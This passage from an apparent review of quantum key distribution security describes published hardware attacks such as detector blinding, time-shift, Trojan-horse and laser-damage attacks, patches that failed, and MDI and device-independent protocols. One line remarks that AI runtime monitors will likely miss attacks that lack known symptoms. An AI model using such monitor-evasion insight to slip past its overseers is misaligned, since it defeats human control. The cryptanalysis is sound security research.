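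Bernstein admits having no experimental evidence for such an attack, and also suggests, much more speculatively, that the laws of physics may rule out a closed laboratory altogether. The 2026 measurements don't come close to showing that. They do support the more modest argument that quantum mechanics does not guarantee a closed laboratory, and that calling a laboratory closed is an engineering claim about shielding, distance and cost.

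### The detectors differ from each other and change over time

Eve can try to attack a receiver with any kind of light that can affect its measurements, not only the kind Alice sends. Alfassi and colleagues give the example of a receiver that treats a late photon exactly like one that arrives on time. The model doesn't include late photons, so Eve can exploit the arrival time.

Early proofs assumed that Bob's detectors for 0 and for 1 were equally efficient. In a gated receiver, however, one detector's window may open slightly before the other's, so an early photon is more likely to set off the first detector and a late photon the second. In the time-shift attack, Eve sends each photon through a slightly shorter or longer path. She doesn't measure it, so she doesn't disturb its state. When Bob announces that he has detected it, she guesses his bit from the path she chose.

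*Quantum hacking* (Zhao, Fung and colleagues, 2007) tested this on a modified ID-500, a commercial system from ID Quantique. At one arrival time, the detector for 0 clicked 10,992 times and the detector for 1 clicked 1,541 times. At another, the counts were 1,231 and 4,059. Eve can hide this imbalance by making 23% of the photons arrive at the first time and the rest at the second, which gives Bob equal numbers of 0s and 1s. These counts imply that she would guess his bit correctly about 81% of the time.

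The error rate was 5.7%, low enough for Alice and Bob to continue. The standard analysis would have let them keep 1,297 bits as a secret key. Zhao and colleagues found that, given what Eve knew, the key could have had at most 1,131 secret bits, so at least 166 of the 1,297 bits, or 13%, were exposed.

The system's own calibration program caused the mismatch. It sets each detector's opening time separately, and sometimes it set them further apart than usual. The gap reached its maximum, about 100 trillionths of a second, in 106 of 2,844 runs of the program. The often-quoted figure that the attack succeeds in about 4% of attempts comes from this count.

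The experiment stopped short of stealing a key. The team replaced the laser with one that had shorter pulses and added a length of fibre to keep the pulses short, arguing that Eve could achieve the same effects from outside. They also used detection counts at fixed delays to calculate the leak, instead of running an eavesdropper against a live session. *Attacks on practical quantum key distribution systems (and how to prevent them)* (2015) also objects that the experimenters had access to the system and applied the delays only when the mismatch was favourable, whereas a real Eve cannot look inside Bob's receiver. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that Eve could instead work out the mismatch by delaying a small sample of photons and seeing from Bob's announcements how many he detected. They found that the mismatch stayed stable for the 15 minutes or so that each experiment lasted, which would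 give her time to do this, but they did not test the procedure.

These objections don't make the assumption true. Zhao and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to make two identical detectors, and the same kind of mismatch can occur in wavelength, polarisation or the angle of the beam. Theorists therefore changed the proofs. *Security proof of quantum key distribution with detection efficiency mismatch* (2008) takes the mismatch into account, and *Practical Countermeasure Against Attacks Exploiting Detection Efficiency Mismatch in Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) lists several later analyses that also do. These analyses require somebody to have characterised the mismatch by measuring how the detectors respond. Two detector studies from 2026 suggest that doing this completely is difficult.

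**Results that depend on the test.** Zaitsev and colleagues tested two samples of a detector designed by the company QRate to see whether the chance of a click rises faster with pulse brightness than it would if the detector responded to each photon independently. If it does, Eve may be able to send pulses that cause a click when they arrive whole but rarely when they split, as in detector blinding.

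Based on tests with 1,000 pulses a second, such an attack would cause a calculated error rate of at least 16.7%, which Alice and Bob would notice. With 100,000 pulses a second, the calculated minimum for one sample fell to 10.1%, below the 11% limit of Shor and Preskill's proof, because the detector's response depended on how much light it had recently received. Somebody who tested the detector only at the lower rate would have concluded that it was safe against this attack.

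Zaitsev and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a brighter pulse makes the detector click earlier, by more than 2 billionths of a second over the range they tested. The detector's gates recur every 3.2 billionths of a second, so Eve might be able to move a click from one bit's time slot into the next. Neither the security proofs nor current certification standards account for this effect. The team outlined two possible attacks but did not carry them out. By their calculation, one would give Eve the whole key with an error rate below 3%, but only in systems without decoy states.

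Security analyses normally treat a detector's dead time, the pause in which it resets after a click, as constant. In *Recovery-Induced Erasure Attack on QKD Systems*, Kuniyil, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured the dead time of one commercial detector and found that it grew from 23.3 to 31.5 billionths of a second as the count rate rose.

They then modelled how Eve might use this in an intercept-and-resend attack. Before resending each photon, she sends a stronger pulse in the same basis but with the opposite bit. If Bob measures in her basis, the strong pulse occupies only the detector that her photon won't reach. If he measures in the other basis, the strong pulse splits and may occupy both detectors, so he tends to miss the photon. These cases would otherwise have caused errors, but they now show up as losses, as in detector blinding. Unlike in detector blinding, Eve doesn't need complete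 control of the detectors.

If s is the chance of a click in the wrong basis divided by the chance in the right one, the error rate is

s / (2(1 + s)).

With no suppression, s is 1 and the error rate is 25%, as in the ordinary attack. To get the error rate below 11%, Eve has to reduce s below 0.282, and she then knows at least 78% of the sifted bits. The dead times were measured, but Kuniyil and colleagues did not run the attack on a QKD system.

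### Eve sends something in

A fibre that carries light out of Alice's device can also carry light in. In a Trojan-horse attack, Eve shines a bright pulse into the device and examines the reflection. The pulse passes through optics that change with Alice's settings, so the reflection can reveal the settings. If Eve learns the basis in time, she can measure Alice's photon correctly and resend it without causing errors. If she learns the complete state, she doesn't need to touch the photon. Alfassi and colleagues call this the large-pulse attack and trace it to a 2001 paper by Vakhitov, Makarov and Hjelme.

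The review *Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) lists defences including optical isolators, which are meant to let light pass in only one direction, narrow filters, and random timing. Real isolators and filters weaken unwanted light but don't eliminate it. With these defences in place, the assumption becomes that Alice's device reveals less than some stated amount, rather than nothing.

In laser seeding, Eve's light changes what Alice sends. Alfassi and colleagues describe a version called injection locking, in which Eve sends specially prepared pulses into Alice's laser and forces it to emit at a wavelength that depends on the state Alice is encoding. Eve can then learn the bit by measuring the wavelength. BB84 checks for disturbance in the property that carries the bit, such as polarisation. It doesn't check the wavelength, because the wavelength isn't supposed to carry any information.

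Eve may also interfere with calibration. A QKD system has to adjust its timing to the length of the fibre, and Eve controls the fibre. In the time-shift experiment, Eve would have had to wait for the calibration program to make an unusually large error by itself. If she could influence the program, she might create the mismatch when she wanted it. Zaitsev and colleagues include tampering with the timing calibration as a possible step in one of their proposed attacks. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest a passive variant, in which Eve studies the radio emissions while the transmitter sends a fixed calibration pattern, then uses what she learns to interpret the random signals that follow. Neither team tested these ideas.

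Attacks on calibration are especially troublesome because the newer proofs depend on measured values. A proof that allows for a known mismatch is valid only if the mismatch still has its measured value when Alice and Bob make their key.

### Eve changes the device

*Creation of backdoors in quantum communications via laser damage* (2015), by Makarov and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, showed that an eavesdropper can create "loopholes on demand" by burning part of the equipment with a laser, even if every component was correctly characterised beforehand. This challenged the view, plausible until then, that the guarantee could be restored if laboratories measured every component carefully and theorists put the results into the proof.

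Physics World's *Lasers burn holes in quantum security systems* (2015) describes how researchers attacked two complete systems. The first used fibre and equipment from ID Quantique. Its defence against Trojan-horse light was a detector in Alice's device that raised an alarm if too much light came in. The researchers disconnected the fibre during one of the system's long recalibrations and shone a laser at this detector, which became partly or completely insensitive. They repeated the experiment on six detectors. The damage left the system permanently open to a Trojan-horse attack in every case, but when they reconnected the fibre, QKD resumed without interruption in only three.

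The second system sent photons through open air. If Eve tilts the beam slightly, the light can miss three of the four fibres that lead to Bob's detectors, so she can choose which detector clicks. Bob's receiver had a pinhole to keep out tilted beams. The laser widened it from 25 to about 150 thousandths of a millimetre, wide enough to let tilted beams through.

In both cases, the laser destroyed a security measure, and a test of the undamaged system would have shown that measure working. The theorist Norbert Lütkenhaus, who was not involved, told Physics World that deliberate damage had not been "on the radar screen" of researchers in the field. He thought manufacturers could respond, for instance by adding another detector to register the damaging light, but that this detector would also have to withstand attack.

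The measurements used to characterise a device describe it at one moment, but the proof applies only if that description is true whenever Alice and Bob make a key. Ordinary wear might change the device slowly and in no particular direction, but an adversary can damage it suddenly with a laser, and will choose the change that helps her most.

In the Singapore experiment, a complete eavesdropper took the key from a working link. None of the experiments described here went that far. The time-shift experiment came closest, since it quantified the loss of secrecy in a modified commercial system. The laser-damage experiments made complete systems vulnerable to attack, but no stolen key was reported. The table lists the main cases.

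| Assumption | What researchers found | How much of the key was exposed | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can observe Alice's electronics | The power supply sounded different for 0 and 1 | Potentially all, to anyone in the room | 1989 |
| Each pulse contains at most one photon | At a mean of 0.1, about 5% of non-empty pulses contain more | All, on a line with high losses; theory only | About 2000 |
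| Light from outside cannot reveal Alice's settings | Reflections can depend on the settings | Potentially all | 2001 |
| Both detectors are equally efficient | Efficiency depended on the arrival time | At least 13%, with a mismatch that arose in about 4% of calibrations | 2007 |
| A characterised device stays the same | A laser disabled an alarm detector and widened a pinhole | Potentially all; no key taken | 2015 |
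| The dead time is constant | It grew by about a third at high count rates | At least 78% of sifted bits, in a model | 2026 |
| The time of a click does not depend on brightness | Clicks moved by more than 2 billionths of a second | All, in a proposed attack on systems without decoys | 2026 |
| Radio emissions reveal nothing | Emissions from an unshielded prototype depended on the state | No key taken; repeated states identified 52–77% of the time | 2026 |

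## Which repairs held?

Researchers have responded to the attacks on QKD in three ways. They have patched equipment so that a known attack fails or raises an alarm. They have extended the security proofs to cover a measured imperfection, which shortens the key. They have also designed protocols whose proofs need fewer assumptions. The patches have the worst record, because several stopped the attack they were designed for but failed against a variation on it. The new protocols have held up best, but they still need some assumptions, and researchers have started to attack those.

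### Patches to the detectors

Within weeks of the 2010 attack on Clavis2 and QPN 5505, Yuan, Dynes and Shields at Toshiba argued in *Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography* (2010) that blinding would fail on most detectors of this type and was "certainly ineffective on any detectors that are operated correctly". They attributed the attack's success to two details of the circuit.

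One was the resistor in the voltage supply, which they considered redundant in a gated detector. When they left it out of their own detector, continuous bright light no longer blinded it. The other was the comparator's threshold. Every gate produces a small electrical signal even in the dark, and the threshold needs to be just high enough to exclude it. In Clavis2 that signal was 35 millivolts, but the threshold was about 80 millivolts. Toshiba's detector, fitted with the same resistor as Clavis2, kept clicking under bright light when the threshold was just above the gate signal. When the team doubled the threshold, 260 microwatts of light blinded the detector.

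The Register's *Quantum crypto hack smacked* reported that the attack had worked only because of implementation errors. But the attackers, Lydersen and colleagues, had not set Clavis2 up badly. They pointed out in their published reply that they had used its factory settings. QPN 5505 had no factory settings, so they followed the manual.

Lydersen and colleagues agreed that Toshiba's changes would make blinding harder, but they had already blinded Clavis2 with the resistor removed. They also noted that Toshiba had heated only one of the two detectors and had operated it at a higher temperature, which might explain why heating hadn't blinded it. More importantly, Eve may not need to blind a gated detector. It is already in linear mode between gates, so she can send her bright pulse just after a gate, and a lower threshold makes this easier. They doubted that "small increments of intuitive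 patches" would solve the problem, and called for a proper implementation and a sufficiently general proof.

**Monitors.** Toshiba's team had also suggested measuring the current through the photodiode, since any attack with bright light should make that current unusually large. *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* had described a light meter at Bob's entrance as a seemingly adequate defence against blinding.

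*Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested a detector with such a current monitor. The monitor read 1.4 microamps in normal use and 31 under continuous blinding, and it raised an alarm at 10. Wu and colleagues then replaced the continuous light with short bursts of pulses. After the longest bursts, the detector stayed blind for about 195 millionths of a second while the current died away. The monitor treated this brief surge as noise and read only 2.1 microamps, too low to raise the alarm.

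Eve then had full control during 690 of the 80,000 gates between the start of one burst and the next. That is less than 1%, but on a long line Bob normally detects far less than 1% of Alice's pulses. Each burst also begins with a click that Eve can't control, which is wrong half the time. Wu and colleagues calculated that, over some distances, Alice and Bob would tolerate these extra errors and accept a key that Eve partly or almost completely knew. They tested the detector on its own, not a complete system.

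*Experimental demonstration of a coherent detector blinding attack* found a similar gap in a receiver for continuous-variable QKD. Its electronics ignored constant light, which made it resistant to the simplest form of blinding, but varying the light still blinded it. In both cases, the designers had looked for a symptom of the attacks they knew about, and a different attack didn't produce that symptom. Runtime monitors for AI systems will probably face the same difficulty.

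**Randomly varied efficiency.** In 2010 ID Quantique filed a patent on a more ambitious repair, which came with its own security analysis. Bob changes the efficiency of his detectors at random. When he halves it, he should detect half as many of Alice's photons. If Eve is forcing the clicks with bright pulses, she shouldn't be able to reproduce this difference, because she doesn't know which setting he has chosen.

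Lim, Walenta and colleagues (2014), in *Random Variation of Detector Efficiency*, turned this into a formula. Bob switches between efficiencies η₁ and η₂, where η₁ is the larger, and records the detection rates R₁ and R₂. He then calculates

γ = (η₁R₂ − η₂R₁) / (η₁ − η₂),

which estimates how often Eve forces a click. (If the result is negative, he sets it to zero.) For very long runs, each sifted bit yields

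r = 1 − h(γ/(2R₁) + Q) − h(Q)

bits of secret key, where Q is the error rate and h the binary entropy, as before.

Suppose the efficiencies are 10% and 5% and the line transmits a tenth of Alice's photons. Without an attack, R₁ is 1% and R₂ is 0.5%, so γ is zero and the formula becomes Shor and Preskill's. If Eve blinds the detectors and forces clicks 1% of the time at both settings, γ is 1%. The formula then gives r = 1 − h(0.5) = 0 even with no errors, so Alice and Bob get no key.

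The analysis assumes that a blinded detector responds the same way at both settings. Lim and colleagues acknowledged that this need not always be true. But they considered it reasonable for the attacks in question, and knew of no demonstration in which Eve had forced clicks in proportion to a detector's efficiency.

ID Quantique put a simpler version into Clavis2, whose hardware couldn't switch quickly between two non-zero efficiencies. A firmware update left out 2% of the gates at random, which set the efficiency to zero in those slots. If the system registered 15 clicks in missing gates over its lifetime, it would shut down until the factory serviced it. The company then gave the updated system to a team at the University of Waterloo to attack.

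Huang, Sajeed and colleagues (2016), in *Testing random-detector-efficiency countermeasure in a commercial system reveals a breakable unrealistic assumption*, found that the update stopped the original attack, in which Eve sent her pulse just after the gate. Any pulse strong enough to cause a click reliably could also cause clicks when the gate was missing. So the team moved the pulse into the gate, where the gate's voltage amplified the detector's response and a weaker pulse was enough. This pulse always caused a click when the gate was there and never when it wasn't, and the attack still worked if the pulse's energy varied by about 15% either way.

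The team then tested the version with two non-zero efficiencies by lowering the detectors' voltage by hand, which cut one detector's efficiency from 22.6% to 12.8%. The lower voltage also made the blinded detector less sensitive to bright pulses. Some pulses therefore caused a click at either setting, while slightly weaker ones caused a click only at the higher setting. Eve could mix the two kinds of pulse to produce whatever ratio of R₁ to R₂ Bob expected. In the example above, she would give him rates of 1% and 0.5%. He would calculate a γ of zero and keep the full key, even though Eve would know all of it.

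Huang and colleagues did not run the complete attack on an installed line. They argued that it should work even if Eve can't open the boxes she is attacking, because she could practise on a system she had bought, but they left this for a future study. Their results do refute the assumption in the analysis. Matthieu Legré, one of the ID Quantique employees who helped to report the repair's failure, had also co-written the paper by Lim and colleagues that proposed the repair.

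**Detectors that test themselves.** The self-testing method of Shen and Kurtsiefer checks the detector directly instead of looking for signs of an attack. Bob shines a lamp on his own detector at unpredictable times. Dim light should produce extra clicks, and bright light should silence the detector. If Eve has blinded the detector, dim light produces too few clicks, and if she is forcing clicks, they continue under bright light.

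According to CQT's *Guarding quantum communication against manipulation* (2025), a normal detector registered about 100 clicks in each 200-microsecond test with the lamp dim, while a manipulated one registered about 10. With the lamp turned up, the normal detector clicked 8 times in 7,608 tests, and the manipulated one clicked in 7,655 of 7,658. QKD manufacturers have licensed the method.

Kurtsiefer says that the test makes no assumptions about the nature of the attack. However, it works only if Eve doesn't know when a test is under way, because otherwise she could let the detector behave normally until the test ends. CQT reports that the researchers still want a rigorous theoretical analysis. *Countermeasure against detector-blinding attack with estimation of secret-key leakage* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates how much of the key an attack exposes instead of only raising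 an alarm.

### Proofs that include the imperfection

If the size of an imperfection is known, Alice and Bob can shorten their key to allow for it. The standard method is called GLLP, after Gottesman, Lo, Lütkenhaus and Preskill, who published it in 2004. It treats some of the sifted bits as completely known to Eve and extracts a key from the others. For weak laser pulses, the known bits are those from pulses with more than one photon. Each sifted bit yields

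r = Δ(1 − h(e₁)) − f h(Q).

Here Δ is the share of sifted bits that came from single photons, and e₁ is the error rate among them. The last term accounts for error correction on all the bits, and f is slightly above 1 because real codes are not perfectly efficient. Alice and Bob can't measure Δ and e₁ directly, but they can bound both with decoy states.

With a mean of 0.5 photons per pulse and a long line, about 61% of Bob's detections come from single photons. If all error rates are 3% and f is 1.2, r is about 0.26. At the same error rates, a perfect single-photon source and perfect error correction would give 0.61, so the imperfections reduce the key by more than half. The formula accounts for these imperfections, but not for any outside its model. Wu and colleagues used it to calculate how much key Alice and Bob would think they had during the pulsed attack, and it overestimated the amount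 because it assumed the detectors were working normally.

Proofs that allow for mismatched detectors also require a shorter key. In the time-shift experiment, it would have been at least 13% shorter. An easier fix is for Bob to swap the roles of his two detectors at random, so that Eve can't tell which one stands for 0. But *A generalized efficiency mismatch attack to bypass detection-scrambling countermeasure* (2021) found that this stops only the original form of the attack. Eve can adapt if she knows the mismatch and how Bob swaps the detectors, and she might be able to estimate both from a few test signals.

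Some source imperfections reduce the key rate much less than others. Suppose that Alice wants to send a photon at 45 degrees and sends it at 47. The GLLP analysis makes the pessimistic assumption that Eve can magnify such a flaw by blocking the photons that give her little information and passing them off as normal losses, so the key rate falls quickly with distance. Loss-tolerant protocols avoid most of this reduction. They use the fact that all polarisation states of a photon, including slightly wrong ones, belong to a two-dimensional space. In such a space, Eve can't identify any of the four BB84 states with certainty, however many photons she blocks.

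This argument fails if the setting also affects something else, such as the wavelength. Tamaki, Curty and colleagues explain in *Deterministic QKD source robust against side-channel attacks* (2026) that the states may then occupy a larger space, in which an eavesdropper can sometimes identify a state with certainty. Some proofs allow for such side channels, but they require someone to measure the leak, and accounting for it generally lowers the key rate.

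How much measuring this takes depends on the attack. Proofs for decoy states usually assume that every laser pulse starts with a random phase, meaning a random position in the cycle of the light wave, and injection locking interferes with that. MIT Technology Review's *There's a new way to break quantum cryptography* describes a 2019 injection-locking attack that still succeeded 36% of the time after a countermeasure. In *Evaluation of quantum key distribution systems against injection-locking attacks*, Wiesemann, Grünenfelder and colleagues (2024) measured how much less random the phases become under outside light, and calculated from this the minimum isolation a transmitter needs. A manufacturer can test a transmitter against that minimum, but the proof then depends on whether the isolation reaches it at every wavelength Eve might use.

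### Measurement-device-independent QKD

In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed measurement-device-independent QKD (MDI-QKD), whose proof needs no assumption about the detectors. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, traditionally called Charlie, which does the measuring that Bob used to do. The proof holds even if Eve runs the station.

1. Alice and Bob each pick a random bit and a random basis, and each sends Charlie a photon in the corresponding BB84 state.
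2. Charlie lets the two photons interfere and measures them together. If the measurement succeeds, he announces one of two results, called ψ⁻ and ψ⁺. He should get one or the other about half the time.
3. Alice and Bob announce their bases and discard the rounds in which they differ.
4. For each remaining round, Charlie's result shows how their bits are related. Bob flips his bit if the two should differ.
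5. They estimate the error rate, correct the errors and apply privacy amplification, as in BB84.

| Charlie's announcement | Both used the rectilinear basis | Both used the diagonal basis |
|---|---|---|
| ψ⁻ | Bits differ | Bits differ |
| ψ⁺ | Bits differ | Bits are equal |

Charlie's announcement reveals whether the bits are equal, but not what they are. If he announces ψ⁻, Alice may have sent 0 and Bob 1, or the reverse, with equal probability.

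Charlie could cheat by measuring each photon separately. Suppose he measures both in the rectilinear basis and announces ψ⁻ whenever his results differ. If Alice and Bob used that basis, he knows both bits and his announcement is correct. If they used the diagonal basis, his results are random and the announcement is wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore 25%, as in the ordinary intercept-and-resend attack, and Alice and Bob abort.

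Blinding Charlie's detectors would let Eve choose what he announces, but this gains her nothing because the proof already assumes she can. Alice and Bob check his announcements against bits that only they know, and neither has a detector for her to blind. Kulik and Molotkov (2023), in *Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, proved the protocol's security directly for untrusted stations and explained why its key-length formula matches that of BB84.

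In *Insecurity of Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, Zaitsev and Acheva (2026) claim to have found an attack on the protocol itself. In their calculation, Charlie adds two photons of his own to the measurement and announces a result only when it helps Eve. She then guesses 69.4% of the sifted bits correctly while causing an error rate of 5.6%, about half the 11% limit.

These figures don't contradict the proof. Eve would guess half the bits correctly without an attack, and being right 69% of the time gives her less than 0.2 bits of information about each key bit. At an error rate of 5.6%, privacy amplification removes h(5.6%), or about 0.31 bits, per key bit. Zaitsev and Acheva also concede that practical systems, which in one standard analysis tolerate error rates of only about 0.5–2.5%, would produce no key under their attack.

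MDI-QKD is harder to build than BB84 because photons from two separate sources have to interfere. According to Wu and colleagues, this difficulty and a relatively low key rate explain why the protocol had not replaced the systems in use by 2020. The protocol's range is no longer a serious objection. *Experimental Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key distribution with Flawed State-Preparation over 300 km* (2026) reports secure key distribution over 303 km, with a key rate that accounts for the uncertainty in the states the transmitters send. The experiment combines two kinds of repair, since the protocol removes the assumption about the detectors and the wider proof weakens the one about the sources.

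**Attacks on the sources.** The security proof for an MDI-QKD system still requires a model of both transmitters. In 2023 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) reported attacks on the modulators, the components that set the state or brightness of each pulse. According to USTC's *Quantum Hacking Alert* (2023), an attacker could obtain the entire key if the modulators lacked adequate protection.

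Many of these components contain lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change under light of certain colours. *Induced-photorefractive attack against Quantum Key Distribution* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports using a few billionths of a watt of outside light to produce this effect in a commercial attenuator, the part that dims Alice's pulses. If Eve can make the attenuator let more light through, Alice sends out more photons than she thinks and miscalculates how many pulses contain only one photon.

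Isolators and filters should keep such light out, but they work better at some wavelengths than at others. *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes* (2023), an audit of a QRate system, concluded that the existing isolation would stop this attack at the system's operating wavelength. The auditors still listed the modulators as a potential vulnerability and recommended tests with blue and green light, which affects the crystal most. *Optical-pumping attack on a quantum key distribution laser source* (Fadeev, Ponosova and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on a laser that emits at 1,550 nanometres. Light at 1,310 nanometres raised the energy of the laser's pulses by 10%.

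Tamaki and colleagues propose a source that would remain secure even if Eve could see what its modulators were doing. The source produces two laser pulses whose relative phase, r, is random. It measures r and shifts the phase of one pulse by r + s, where s depends on Alice's choice of bit and basis. The random phase r cancels out in the light Alice sends to Charlie or Bob, leaving only s. A Trojan-horse attack on the modulator would reveal r + s to Eve, but she could learn nothing about s without r, which acts as a random key encrypting s.

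The team has not built this source, although experiments have demonstrated the techniques it needs. The design itself assumes that the pulses from different lasers overlap perfectly, that their phases are random, and that Eve does not learn the measured value of r. It also assumes that the electrical signals driving the components do not leak Alice's choices. Tamaki and colleagues say essentially every QKD system makes this last assumption, and the radio measurements on NEC's prototype show that it needs checking.

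### Device-independent QKD

In device-independent QKD (DI-QKD), the proof infers security from observed statistics, without modeling how the quantum devices work internally. The statistics come from a Bell test, usually the CHSH version (named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt).

Alice and Bob share many pairs of entangled particles. For each pair, Alice measures in one of two ways, A or A′, and Bob in one of two ways, B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. They then combine the averages of the products of their results:

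S = ⟨AB⟩ + ⟨A′B⟩ + ⟨AB′⟩ − ⟨A′B′⟩.

Suppose each particle carried a fixed answer to both of its possible measurements. For a single pair, the sum would be B(A + A′) + B′(A − A′). Since A and A′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is always zero and the sum is 2 or −2. The average therefore can't exceed 2. Entangled particles measured at suitable angles give about 0.71 for each of the first three averages and −0.71 for the last. S then reaches 2√2, or about 2.83, the most quantum mechanics allows.

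If Eve had a list of all the results in advance, the results would be fixed and S could be at most 2. A higher value therefore limits what she can know, whoever built the devices. In 2009 Stefano Pironio and colleagues published a formula for the secret key per bit in very long runs, for a broad class of attacks:

r = 1 − h(Q) − h((1 + √((S/2)² − 1)) / 2).

The last term accounts for what Eve might know. It is 1 when S is 2, which leaves no key, and 0 when S is 2.83. The formula estimates Eve's knowledge from S alone, whereas BB84 uses the error rate and a model of the detectors.

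**A faked violation.** The test is only valid if Alice and Bob count every round. If they ignore rounds in which a detector stays silent, Eve can prepare fixed answers and keep a detector silent whenever its answer would weaken the correlation. The remaining rounds can give a value above 2 without any entanglement. In 2011 Gerhardt and colleagues, who had built the complete eavesdropper in Singapore, used this detection loophole to fake a Bell violation with classical light on ordinary laboratory equipment.

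A Bell test can't simply be added to an existing system. In *Detection of blinding attack in quantum key distribution*, Dušek and Joshi (2016) suggested that Bob sometimes measure BB84 photons at two additional angles and check the CHSH value. In their model, blinding either keeps that value at or below 2 or produces no clicks at those angles. They acknowledged that the check would miss the time-shift attack, which doesn't change the quantum state. They also calculated the value only from photons that Bob detects, so the detection loophole stays open.

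Most DI-QKD experiments handle lost photons with event-ready entanglement. Alice and Bob each hold an atom or ion, which emits a photon towards a station between them. A detection there signals that the two atoms or ions are entangled, and only then do Alice and Bob choose their measurements. If a photon is lost in the fibre, the round never starts, so there is no missing result to ignore.

*Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first device-independent experiments, published in 2022. One used trapped ions joined by 3.5 metres of fibre and produced a key with a security proof for a run of finite length. The others, with single atoms and with entangled photons, showed that a positive key rate was feasible over several hundred metres, but only in the limit of infinitely long runs.

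Lu and colleagues extended the finite-length result to 11 km. Over 26 days, they entangled 1.2 million pairs of atoms and measured S at 2.612 and an error rate of 2.85%. Pironio's formula gives about 0.41 bits of key per pair for these values. After allowing for the finite run and the many rounds used for testing or discarded, Lu's team estimated 0.112 bits per pair, with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. That comes to about 135,000 bits, or 0.06 bits a second, so a 256-bit key takes more than an hour. At 100 km, the key rate was positive only in the limit of infinitely long runs. The fibre was on spools, and all the equipment was in one laboratory.

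*An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (Meiers, Haen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another experiment has reached similar distances, 10 km for finite runs and 101 km assuming infinitely long runs. The paper's own set-up has an ion at only one end. The second station measures the photon directly, which makes it much simpler. The team measured S at 2.75, above the 2.362 that their model requires.

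They estimate 69 secret bits from about four days of operation, again in the limit of infinitely long runs. They explicitly claim neither device-independent security nor a final key, because they used the same data to tune and evaluate the analysis. They also left out the 62% of trials in which they couldn't read the ion's state, after checking that these failures did not depend on the choice of measurement.

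The device-independent proof does not rely on a model of the quantum devices, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob have secure laboratories, private random numbers, trusted ordinary computers and an authenticated channel. *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012) sets out these conditions.

| What the proof needs | BB84 | MDI-QKD | DI-QKD |
|---|---|---|---|
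| Detectors match their model | Yes | No | No |
| Sources match their model | Yes | Yes | No |
| The laboratories leak nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eve can't predict the random choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary computers and messages are trustworthy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old devices don't reveal earlier keys | Follows from the device model | Follows from the source model | Needs a separate assumption |

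Preventing leaks remains an engineering task. When Lu and colleagues read out an atom, it gave off light that could have escaped through the fibre and revealed the result, so they opened the path for only 200 billionths of a second in each trial and used filters that cut the unwanted light by a factor of more than 10 million. Meiers and colleagues also use filters to stop Eve from shining her own light on the ion. A Bell test can't confirm that these filters work, because a device can violate the inequality perfectly and still send its results to Eve afterwards.

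Reusing the devices creates another problem, called the memory attack. Suppose that Eve manufactured the devices and gave them a memory. On the first day they follow the protocol, and Alice and Bob get a secure key, but each device keeps a record of its results. Later, a device replaces a few of its new results with bits from that record. The replaced results look like ordinary noise. When Alice and Bob publish some of their results to estimate the error rate, Eve can read the old bits among them. The attack needs no leak from the laboratory, because Alice and Bob publish the information themselves.

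Alice and Bob could encrypt the results they compare, but a device can still leak an old key by making the protocol fail on a date that encodes it. Using several isolated devices on each side limits what one failure can reveal. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that this would be enough if Alice and Bob only ever exchanged keys with each other.

This repair doesn't help Alice if she also deals with other people. In the paper's example, Alice is a merchant, and Bob uses a key to send her a credit card number. The next day, Eve poses as a customer, runs the protocol with Alice, and learns about Bob's key from the results Alice's device produces. Alice could destroy or permanently isolate each device after use, but that would be expensive and often impractical.

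Barrett and colleagues saw no complete defence, and later work has not found one. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) calls the question open, and *The future of secure communications* (2025) lists gaps in each of the main defences. Memory can cause problems even within a single session. *Memory effects in device-dependent and device-independent cryptography* (2023) shows that several existing proof techniques don't directly apply if a device's earlier results can affect its later ones. Assuming that such effects don't occur would solve this but make the proof less device-independent.

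MDI-QKD avoids the memory attack at its measuring station, because Charlie never holds a secret he could reveal later. The attack also fails if Alice and Bob have good reason to trust their devices, but then they are relying on the manufacturer again.

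## Were the security proofs themselves correct?

The attacks described so far worked because real devices violated the proofs' assumptions. None of them exploited a mistake in a proof, but that doesn't show that the proofs were correct. QKD proofs have had three kinds of problem that can leave a real system unprotected. Some contained mathematical errors, some described a slightly different protocol from the one Alice and Bob run, and some assumed something that no device can satisfy.

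### Parts that don't fit together

Tupkary and colleagues reviewed the proofs for the version of BB84 that most real systems use, with weak laser pulses and decoy states. They want a proof to state its protocol, assumptions and security definition exactly, and to give a useful key rate. They also want a proof that trained mathematicians can check, that others can adapt when the protocol changes, and that theorists can extend to imperfect hardware. They call the existing literature a patchwork because each paper deals with one part of the problem, and the parts often rest on different assumptions or describe different protocols. They think most of the tools for a complete proof exist, but that no publication they reviewed had combined them correctly.

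One common gap is the unjustified assumption that Eve attacks every pulse in the same way, independently of the others, which makes a proof much easier. Some authors defend this assumption on the grounds that it reflects current technology, but Eve could easily violate it by measuring odd-numbered pulses in one basis and even-numbered pulses in the other. Other authors cite results from 2005 showing that, for ideal single photons, it is enough to consider such attacks. Those results rely on a symmetry that doesn't obviously extend to laser pulses, where Eve might split off photons in some rounds but not in others.

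The assumption also affects the statistics. Suppose Eve tosses a coin once and, depending on the result, causes an error in every round or in none. The expected error rate is 50%, but Alice and Bob will always observe 0% or 100%. Any formula that predicts an observed rate close to the expected one is wrong here, because such formulas hold only if the rounds are independent or meet some similar condition.

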